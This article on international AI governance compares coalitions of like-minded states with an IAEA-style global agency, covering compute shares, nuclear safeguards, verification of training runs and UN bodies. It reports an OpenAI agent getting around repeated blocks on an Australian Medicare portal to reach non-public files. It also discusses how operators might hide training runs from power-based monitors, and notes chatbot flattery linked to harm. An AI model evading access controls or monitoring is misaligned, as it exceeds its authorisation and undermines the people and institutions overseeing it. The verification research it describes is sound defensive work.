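# Coalitions of like-minded states and a single international agency as ways to govern advanced AI

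## What a coalition of states and a global agency would each do

International AI governance is the effort by states to agree on and enforce common rules for artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Rule-makers usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them or by their scores on capability tests. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of these models, and people around the world use them.

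States that want common rules for advanced AI can start in two ways. Countries that share certain values can agree on rules among themselves and admit others later, or governments can set up a single agency, open to every state, to write the rules or check that states and companies follow them. As of late 2026, partial versions of such coalitions exist, but a global agency is still mostly a proposal.

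### Why one country's rules may not be enough

A government can regulate companies on its own territory, but it has far less control over models built abroad, even though their effects cross borders.

In 2026, an American company's AI test affected an Australian agency. On June 18, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools) was researching public medical spending for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It got around repeated blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. OpenAI noticed in August. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the company wrote on September 10 to a public inbox that officials opened once a day, and the department took five more days to tell the country's cyber security centre. The damage seems to have been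 slight, since the portal held aggregate statistics and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But the two countries' close military alliance did not get the news to Canberra any sooner.

Misuse of AI also crosses borders. Russian operatives with ChatGPT accounts described in their internal reports how they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. One such event did take place, and a Polish news report about it prompted a Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's admirers, according to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write up their work for superiors, so the case is better evidence of the campaign's reach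 than of what AI added to it. Still, it involved an American product, Russian users, Peruvian schools and Polish politics, and OpenAI itself closed the accounts.

Capabilities can also spread from one country to another. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has accused Chinese AI firms of trying to extract and copy Claude's capabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Capabilities spread more simply when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so one country's rule about release protects its people only until somebody elsewhere releases a comparable model.

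National law is of some use here. In response to the Medicare breach, Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, pointed out that unauthorised intrusion into computers is already a crime and that governments might start by enforcing the laws they have (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). That seems right, but a prosecutor in Canberra who wants logs and witnesses from a company in San Francisco needs American help, and a prosecution comes after the harm. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) concludes more generally that domestic governance alone can neither secure the benefits of AI nor deal with its risks.

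### Where the computing power is

Although AI's effects spread widely, its development is concentrated in a few places. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters of AI computers in 2025, China had about 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. US institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions elsewhere 13. The supply chain is even more concentrated. At several steps a single firm has 80% or more of the world market: ASML in Europe for the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in East Asia for making leading chips, and Nvidia in the United States for designing them.

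These percentages are based on a dataset from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues gathered public information on AI supercomputers up to March 2025. They estimate that it covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, though they think the split between countries is broadly representative. They also warn that a machine's location does not show who uses it, since customers abroad can rent time on it. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because so little is public about China's systems.

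A newer estimate by the research group Epoch AI, where several of the dataset's compilers work, uses customs records and domestic production to track the chips themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes for itself. Both methods give the United States a share of roughly three quarters. China's share is much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 equals that of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its middle estimate would be about a third of all the computing power China has.

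If the figures are roughly right, an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover about nine tenths of the computing power in the dataset, leaving about one tenth for an agreement among all other countries. The imbalance would remain even if the figures had large errors. Yet those other countries have good reason to want a say. The panel found that most of them depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit, and 118 countries take no part in the main discussions of how to govern AI.

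### The two models defined

A values-based coalition is a group of states that coordinates AI rules and admits members by commitment to stated principles, such as democracy or human rights. This definition excludes democracies that endorse one another's values but have no common rules on AI, as well as states that share rules but would admit any state they found useful.

A values-based coalition on AI would resemble several familiar kinds of group but differ from each. Members of a military alliance owe one another defence, and strategic position can outweigh principle in choosing them. Portugal, for example, was a founding member of NATO in 1949, when it was a dictatorship. Members of a trade bloc owe one another access to markets. The European Union is the most similar, because it requires democracy and respect for human rights of countries that want to join. But only European states may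 apply, and members accept a shared body of law, overseen by a court, on subjects ranging from fisheries to medicines. A coalition on AI could take members from any continent and would bind them only on that subject.

Other groups are held together only by interests. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative, aims to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Germany, Kazakhstan and Panama all joined through the same summit in June 2026. The first pilot project concerns Panama's ports. One way to tell such a group from a values-based coalition is to ask what would make a member lose its place. Cancelling elections should do so in a values-based coalition, while losing a port might matter more in a supply-chain group. Real groups mix the two motives, so the labels fit some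 of them only in part.

A universal agency is one international organisation, open to all states, with its own staff and a mandate to set or check AI rules. Most people who propose one have in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. The idea drew wide attention in 2023. Because states can choose not to join, such an agency could still lack the two members that matter most.

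An agency differs from a discussion forum in its staff and mandate. All 193 UN member states had a seat at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue held two days of plenary sessions and will meet again in May 2027, but it has no inspectors and no rules to apply. The UN's scientific panel is not an agency in this sense either, since its task is to assess evidence without prescribing policy.

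A global agency would count as multilateral under both definitions cited in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025), but a coalition of like-minded states, such as democracies, would meet only the first. That is John Ruggie's classic definition of multilateralism as the coordination of three or more states under general principles of conduct. Vincent Pouliot also requires dialogue to be inclusive and free of discrimination, which rules out "minilateral" deals among a few states, coalitions of the willing and concerts of great powers. A coalition that screens its members doesn't meet this requirement, so its defenders have to argue that the benefits of screening outweigh the loss of inclusiveness.

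### The tasks

Natorski reports that Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos sorted 47 proposals for global AI institutions into seven functions, from building scientific consensus to emergency response and joint research. Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed four separate bodies for frontier AI. Six tasks come up often enough in working examples and current proposals to serve as a common list for both a coalition and an agency: setting standards, testing models, verifying conduct, sharing incident reports, controlling chips and sharing benefits.

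Setting standards means deciding what developers must do and which developers the rule covers. Coverage is commonly set by a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which the rule applies to a model or developer. A coalition can probably agree on a standard sooner, but countries would have a stronger obligation to follow a universal agency's standard that they had helped write.

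Testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and an audit is an examination by evaluators independent of the developer. Both require scarce skill and, above all, access. The UN panel found that developers still design most safety tests themselves and that government experts mainly see the results companies choose to share. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days with a model before release, and it disclaims any licensing power. An international body that sought mandatory access to American models would therefore be seeking more than the US government does.

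In verification, unlike testing, one state or an agency checks that another state is keeping its commitments, such as a promise to allow no training run above a certain size without notice. Friendly governments may accept much of this on trust, but rivals will not. A neutral inspectorate is therefore most useful between rivals, who are also the least likely to let inspectors in.

Incident reporting is much less demanding. The Medicare case required little more than a deadline and a monitored mailbox. G7 governments discussed incident sharing at their June 2026 summit. States that would never open their laboratories to each other might still agree to share warnings, so a broad membership could take on this task early.

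A coalition is better placed than a universal agency to restrict chip sales. A few firms in a few places make the crucial parts, so the governments that host those firms can act without asking the rest of the world. A universal agency would include the states being targeted, and they would be very unlikely to vote for such restrictions. Buyers can still get around a small group's restrictions, however. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI also notes that American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power located outside China, subject to some restrictions on users and uses.

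The last task, sharing benefits, covers access to models and computing power, along with the training and institutions that countries need to use them. Safety specialists tend to treat it as a side issue, but governments do not. In the consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. An agency that offered only inspections would have little to attract the many countries with no frontier developers. A coalition faces the same problem when it tries to add members.

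### A dangerous model outside the coalition

Suppose thirty democracies, including the United States, agree that nobody may release a model above a certain compute threshold until independent evaluators have checked whether it could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The members pay for the evaluators, and their companies put up with the delay.

A company in a country outside the group trains a comparable model on rented chips, skips the check and publishes the weights. Within a day, people in all thirty countries have copies. The coalition had no right to question the company during training. It can now cut off the company's chips and cloud services, which may hinder its next model but won't affect the one already released. The outsider has benefited from whatever safety the members' caution produced without sharing the burden, which economists call free riding.

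A universal agency in the coalition's place could have sent inspectors to ask about the training run months before the release, but only if the company's home country had joined and the treaty allowed it. Both conditions are hard to meet. Every state that disliked inspections had a chance to weaken the clause during the negotiations, and the agency might have been left with only the right to receive an annual letter.

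The coalition's strong rule therefore did not apply, while the agency's rule might have applied but been too weak to help. Kerry and colleagues generally expect cooperation to be deepest among like-minded allies, and common ground to be narrower in any body that includes more countries. They would not build either model on its own, and prefer a loose network of many institutions to any central one. A later section covers the theory behind this tradeoff between depth and breadth.

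How much the gap matters depends on which countries are outside the coalition. A small country with no chip industry needs hardware or cloud services that coalition members may control, and the threat of losing them could be enough to make it comply. But China makes some of its own chips and produced a third of the world's notable models in 2025. A coalition without China leaves out the country most able to train the model in the example, while an agency that includes China would be only as effective as the inspections China accepts.

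### Four questions for every case

The proposals and institutions in the following sections differ in size, legal form and ambition, and it is hard to tell from their names what they do. They can be compared by asking the same four questions about each.

Membership may depend on a state's values, geography or place in the supply chain, or it may be open to any state. This choice determines how much of the world's frontier development the rules can cover.

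A declaration that doesn't bind its members can gather signatures quickly, but governments and companies will resist burdensome duties, such as submitting models for audit or reporting an incident within days.

The developer, a national regulator, other member states or an agency's own inspectors may check whether a commitment is being kept. If only the developer checks, the commitment is about as reliable as the developer's word.

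A coalition might deny outsiders access to chips or markets, help them in exchange for following the rules, or leave them alone. This choice determines whether states can comfortably stay out. A universal agency faces the same choice as soon as one important state declines to join.

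## The proposal for an atomic-energy-style agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for a global AI agency. Its powers are narrower than its reputation suggests, and they are weakest over the countries that have nuclear weapons.

### How nuclear inspection works

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. Its statute took just under three years to negotiate and came into force on 29 July 1957, according to the IAEA's own legal history. The statute requires the agency to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes. Countries that wanted reactors or cancer treatments therefore had a reason to join.

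The IAEA's director general and about 2,500 staff answer to a Board of Governors from 35 countries and to an annual conference of all members. Thirteen of the 35 hold seats because they are the most advanced in nuclear technology. The agency's safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. According to the US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards*, this work involved about 270 inspectors and cost about €148 million in 2020, compared with a New York City police budget of more than $5 billion.

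The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, determines which countries must accept inspection. Its nuclear-weapon states are the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member forgoes nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. In return, the treaty recognises a right to civilian nuclear technology and commits its members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The five need not admit inspectors but may volunteer sites, some of which the agency uses to test new equipment. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and inspectors there see only the items specified in separate agreements.

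In a state without nuclear weapons, the process starts with the government declaring how much nuclear material it holds and where. It then reports imports, exports and other changes. Inspectors count fuel rods and containers, take measurements and compare the results with the declared figures. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material. The agency defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much within a month, or within three months if the plutonium is still in irradiated fuel.

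Inspectors can't find undeclared nuclear material just by checking a state's records. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq, even though Iraq had a safeguards agreement. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them look for undeclared activity. The agency usually gives at least 24 hours' notice of such visits, though two hours can be enough at a site where inspectors are already working. In 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements also had a protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, while for 61 states it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

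If the agency's staff find a breach, the director general reports it to the Board, which can refer the case to the Security Council, and the Council can impose sanctions. Other governments therefore decide whether to act on the agency's findings. The process can be slow. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran, and the IAEA spent years asking Iran to explain them. After military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors had to regain access. By November they had visited many of the undamaged facilities but could not yet carry out full inspections (IAEA, 2025). North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and exploded a nuclear device three years later.

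### From a 2023 blog post to a full design

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency in OpenAI's blog post *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023). The agency would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power; developers below it would need no licence. It would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and place restrictions on deployment and security. Companies could adopt some of these requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could then put them into law. The founders wanted the agency to focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and to let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say.

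The post described the agency in a few sentences and didn't specify who would found it or what would happen to a country that refused to join. The UN Secretary-General and the Pope were among those who voiced similar ideas that year, also without much detail. Later proposals are more specific about timing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's 2025 proposal for a UN-convened agency that would begin with talks between the United States and China and exist in an initial form by 2028.

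The fullest design is in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote in 2024 and posted in 2025. The design has three connected parts. The paper also proposes a joint American-led AI project, but the three parts don't depend on it.

The proposal builds on national laws that would require companies to notify their government before any training run above a compute threshold, which Belfield puts at about 10²⁶ operations. In time, companies would also have to submit a risk assessment, protect the model against theft, let auditors see how large data centres are using their chips, and wait for independent tests before release. Regulators might eventually have to approve a run before it began.

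An International AI Agency would align these national rules and monitor them. Like the IAEA, it would set safeguards, check compliance and spread the benefits of the technology. Belfield expects it to grow out of joint work between government testing institutes. Its first checks would be mild, such as confirming that companies had published the documents they promised, and inspections of data centres would come last. Robert Trager and colleagues propose certifying whole jurisdictions instead of checking individual firms and sites, an alternative discussed in a later section.

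The Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to comply. Its members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant, much as the NPT restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to countries without safeguards. Belfield argues these chips are hard to stockpile because each generation soon becomes outdated, so a state that lost access would fall behind. The AI chip supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each item on the list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making the chips have one to three.

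Belfield's design was meant to build on national rules, including a 2023 American executive order that required developers to report large training runs. The White House revoked the order in January 2025, and the federal testing scheme of June 2026 is voluntary. The country with most of the computing power therefore has no federal requirement of this kind for an agency to harmonise with other countries' rules.

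### A declared training run

Suppose a member state tells the agency that a company will train a model at a named data centre, using 50,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, the site can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. The company declares a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

Inspectors could begin by counting the chips and matching their serial numbers to a registry. No international registry exists yet, but Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start one. Governments could also watch the data centres' gates to check that nobody moves chips in or out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates such joint monitoring as feasible in under two years, because data centres already have fences and cameras, and American and Soviet inspectors did something similar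 at missile plants.

Inspectors could next check the company's records. They could ask for the code, the data and copies of the model saved during training, then repeat short stretches of the run on a secure computer to see whether they get the same result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device, so far only a schematic design, that would sit on a data centre's link to the outside world and keep coded fingerprints of all the traffic. The company would later have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints.

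The totals then have to add up, as they do for nuclear material. Here, about 4 × 10²⁵ operations are unaccounted for. The chips might have stood idle, or the company might have trained a second model. The missing amount is four times the threshold at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. But if the chips ran at only three-quarters of the assumed speed, nothing is missing. An error of that size in the speed estimate could therefore hide a powerful model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating a cluster's true working speed as an open research problem.

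The same state may have other data centres that it says only run finished models for customers. Power meters could help check that claim. Training on many chips alternates between heavy calculation and communication about once a second, which creates a rhythm in power use. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) noted that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Six months later, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reported such rates. Its detector caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The best concealment method tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but a full day of observation still exposed at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, this method also required roughly twice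 as much computation, or more, to reach the same result.

All the power data came from simulations, and other work with a similar rhythm can set off the detector. Even so, rivals need inspections that don't depend on trusting the operator's chips or staff, and this method offers that because the meter sits outside the operator's control.

Checks at declared sites would not reveal a data centre that the state had kept secret. Baker and colleagues treat finding secret data centres as a separate problem, to be addressed mainly through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Satellites can also help, because large sites give off heat and draw a lot of power. Nuclear inspections failed in this respect when they missed Iraq's hidden programme.

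Inspectors would also struggle to determine what the model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges or measure isotopes without being as capable as the people who run the plant, whereas testing a model for dangerous abilities takes skill comparable to the developer's. From a perfect count of operations, the agency would learn how big the training run was, but testers would still have to find out whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

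Inspections could also expose secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative defines ideal verification as a demonstration that one side is following the rules while both sides' most important secrets stay safe. The more closely an inspector examines a model's code and weights, the more the inspector could steal. Concerns about trade secrets have blocked inspections before. In the 1990s, Belfield recounts, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason.

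### What is ready now

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on features inside the chips, two on devices attached from outside, and three on people. Programmes for whistleblowers and interviews need little new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The researchers found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect that operators could get round the chip features and external devices until much more research is done.

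Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that cloud companies' billing records and rough power monitoring are usable today. The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of what a company trained, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. If work began in 2026, they would be in wide use in the early or middle 2030s. By then China may make enough advanced chips of its own to ignore any feature that American designers build in.

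Perfect security isn't necessary, however. A state that owns thousands of chips could open and alter a few, but altering them all would be very expensive. Ansari therefore recommends that chips, like nuclear seals, show evidence of tampering.

Some of the IAEA's simpler practices would transfer to AI immediately. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compared 24 of the agency's tools with possible AI versions. A shared database of news, patents, shipping records and company announcements did best, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Full hardware inventories, the closest match to accounting for nuclear material, scored low on feasibility because an institution would need the power to demand them.

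*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't establish, and inspectors to confirm that those chips stay off. That would work technically with today's tools, but it would also shut down commercial services that many people rely on, so governments would probably accept it only if they were already very frightened.

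### Copied weights and cheaper training

Safeguards for a model's weights have to prevent theft, because accounting won't reveal it afterwards. When 8 kilograms of plutonium leave a store, the store has 8 kilograms less, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. An inspector could return the next day and find every chip in place and every record in order, without knowing that a second copy existed in another country.

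Some object that AI is intangible software, but Belfield replies that training it takes costly chips and enormous amounts of electricity, and that an agency can monitor training before any weights exist to be copied. This is a good reply for the largest training runs but a weaker one for work done after them. Adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it, and developers can also use a large model to teach a smaller one. Ansari points out that much of this activity could fall below any practical threshold.

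A compute threshold also becomes outdated, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The amount of plutonium in a bomb, by contrast, has a physical basis and changes little. If the computation required halved every year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations at the start would take about 10²⁵ a little over three years later. The agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspect more and more companies, or miss models with that capability. Training across several distant sites is a further difficulty. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way, but these are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the largest runs.

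Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports that Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers an AI counterpart of the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control. That conclusion is too strong if the agency's only aim is to monitor the most advanced AI. An agency that saw the biggest training runs a year or two before cheaper imitations appeared could give governments time to prepare, though it could not keep the capability scarce for decades, as the nuclear regime has done with bombs.

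### The case for one agency

The main attraction of a universal agency is that rivals could both belong to it. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't tell whether others are doing the same, because acting alone could put them at a disadvantage. Inspections in an allied country such as Canada would do little to reassure American officials who worry about a secret Chinese training run.

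A single standard would help companies too. Belfield notes that developers don't want to send slightly different information to a dozen governments, or repeat expensive work to satisfy each one. However, testing institutes in allied countries could provide much of this benefit without a global agency.

Gabriel Accascina makes a different argument in his opinion piece *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (2026). The UN's work on AI concerns how societies receive the technology, and it has no technical staff where companies build and release AI. British and American institutes test frontier models by agreement with the developers, and Accascina asks why the other 191 member states should not have the same assurance. The IAEA provides something like this, since a country with no nuclear industry benefits from inspections it could never carry out itself.

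Rivals can verify each other without an agency, however. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest precedent for a limit on AI may be START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals and check each other directly. It ran for 15 years, and either side could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. If the United States and China were the only states that mattered, an AI version of START would be simpler to negotiate than a new organisation. The advantage of an agency is that other countries would get the results from a source other than the two governments.

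### Inspecting the powers that matter

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor template for an AI agency in one respect. Its inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and largely exempt the five that had already built them. An AI agency would need to focus on the countries that already have the most advanced AI. If an agreement gave the United States and China the privileges of nuclear-weapon states, inspectors would mainly visit countries with little advanced AI to inspect.

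The two powers would have to accept a duty that the nuclear powers never accepted under the NPT. Belfield doubts that China would join, because of its general hostility with the United States, its objections to American chip controls, and allied fears that inspectors would spy. He thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely. The chip agreement, too, needs the active support of only five producers (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea). So the most detailed plan for an "IAEA for AI" would probably begin as a coalition with an agency's staff and procedures.

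A state could also refuse to comply after joining. An agency modeled on the IAEA would refer the worst violations to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. If the agency reported that one of them had broken the rules, that country could block any sanctions. Withholding chips from either country would be a weak substitute for sanctions.

Members would disagree about access to chips as well as about the great powers. Countries that import chips would notice that the rules gave a few producers control over their access. Non-nuclear states have long complained about a similar division in the NPT between haves and have-nots. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent losing access to chips if they lacked adequate regulation of their own. Countries would find it even harder to accept features that let a foreign authority disable chips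 remotely, since the IAEA has no comparable power to shut down a reactor.

Slow negotiation is an equally serious problem. The IAEA's statute was negotiated fairly quickly, but the agency did not get its standard agreement on comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s. The protocol that lets it search properly for undeclared work came in 1997, forty years after its founding. Belfield replies that a new agency could start with modest tasks and acquire powers gradually, as the IAEA did, but AI changes too quickly for that approach to suit it. A crisis might speed up negotiations, and Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11 as shocks that produced relatively fast cooperation. An agency that relied on a disaster to acquire its powers would get them too late to prevent that disaster, though preparing verification technology beforehand would at least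 shorten the delay.

### A mandate limited to extreme risks

An organisation responsible for everything people worry about in AI would have to take a position on censorship, copyright, jobs and much else. Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, is sceptical of the idea. He told RIA Novosti (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026) that nobody could lump together what is happening in Russia, China and the United States and pretend to govern it. The Russian state agency's headline described him as opposing global control of AI, but he also called for some common criteria and for work with the leading companies to secure minimum guarantees, which sounds like a smaller version of the IAEA's current work.

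OpenAI's founders had already suggested the remedy in 2023, when they proposed limiting their agency to existential risk. Governments that disagree about censoring chatbots can still both want to stop a terrorist from building a pathogen, or an AI system from escaping human control. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on very little about how people should live, but they still counted each other's missiles. If this is right, the usual reason for starting with like-minded countries is much weaker for the most dangerous systems.

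The argument is sound about values, but an agreement needs more than shared values. Governments must also believe that the danger is real, and Belfield concedes that scientists have no consensus about the risks of coming generations of models. They must agree on a technical rule that captures the danger, which Baker and colleagues describe as a hard problem in itself. And a training run that might produce a dangerous model might also produce a military or commercial lead, which even governments with identical values could refuse to give up. The obligations could also be heavy despite the narrow subject, since the founders' agency would have had the power to inspect companies and restrict what they released.

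A narrow mandate also removes the part of the IAEA's bargain that attracted most of its members, which was help with medicine, farming and electricity. Countries that train no frontier models would get only reassurance from such an AI agency, but the agency might not need many of them at first. The United States, China and the few states that supply their chips could set up the inspections among themselves and let others join later. The agency would then be open to all countries but built around the interests of perhaps half a dozen.

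## The United Nations dialogue and the 2026 call for a new institution

The UN, with its universal membership, has so far produced a yearly conference and a panel of scientists, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 without a vote. In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission asked for something stronger. Two months later the UN Secretary-General urged governments to agree on a framework within a year, but none of these steps yet binds a state or a company.

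### Two bodies with small mandates

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in 2023. The body proposed a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, and governments accepted both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation adopted in September 2024. The UN General Assembly set out the terms for both in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

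The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve three-year terms. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality, so Americans and Chinese together can hold at most four seats. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country.

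The panel reviews existing research and publishes one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs on particular topics. Under the resolution, its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it has no right to test a model or demand documents from a company. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*, his speech at the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, Guterres promised that the panel would be the world's "early warning system". But because the panel reviews existing research, it will usually learn of a dangerous ability only after a developer or a government institute has written about it.

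The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year alongside another UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society attend. The co-chairs write a summary, but nobody negotiates a text. The mandate comes closest to negotiation for the second Dialogue, in 2027, when the co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact.

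Neither body may deal with military AI. The UN has to staff both from its existing budget, supplemented by voluntary contributions. The General Assembly may reconsider both mandates when it reviews the compact at the session that opens in September 2027.

In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) argue for working through the UN, though they concede that the G7 and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, can move faster on technical standards. They argue that only the UN can bring together the governments that regulate AI, the companies that build it and the people it affects. They want the Dialogue to produce a "roadmap" with six annexes, the first of which would be a common framework for testing frontier models. The list is sensible, but governments would have to negotiate the annexes, and the Assembly designed the Dialogue as a forum without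 negotiations. Norway, which funded the paper, co-sponsored the call for a new institution eight months later.

### The Geneva session and the panel's report

The organisers of the first Dialogue, held on 6 and 7 July 2026, consulted for six months beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, ahead of safety. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

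Most votes at the UN belong to countries with little AI computing capacity, which helps explain the governments' ranking. Camelli and de Mooij cite a finding by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. A government in that position can't test a model and may have no one who could read a test report critically, so it has good reason to want engineers and computers before rules. The two priorities also overlap, since training a country's own evaluators serves both. Still, if a universal agency gave each member an equal vote on its budget, much of the money would probably go to training and access, and its founders would have to plan for that.

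At the session, Guterres asked for a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and data centres that run entirely on renewable power by 2030. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject outside the Dialogue's mandate. The United States sent a White House science adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Commission's Roberto Viola asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. Later that month, Tanner and colleagues convened a private discussion of the summer's summits. They report that several participants saw Geneva as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract and couldn't see what would come next.

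The most practical proposal to come out of Geneva was Costa Rica's suggestion that countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that regulators in other countries could use. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) favours this approach because the measures are technical and can go ahead despite political tension. It also accepts that the Dialogue can't impose binding constraints on the United States or China.

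The scientific panel presented its preliminary report at the same session. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Besides noting the concentration of computing power, the panel found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. It documented links between flattery by chatbots and severe harm to users' mental health. It also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument worldwide, most of them voluntary and run by companies.

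The report's main argument is that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Yet the co-chairs declined to recommend any policy because they thought this would politicise the panel's work. The resolution left them little choice, and for good reason. If the panel had recommended compulsory audits, governments that dislike audits could have dismissed its findings about control as lobbying. The UN's climate panel works under a similar restriction.

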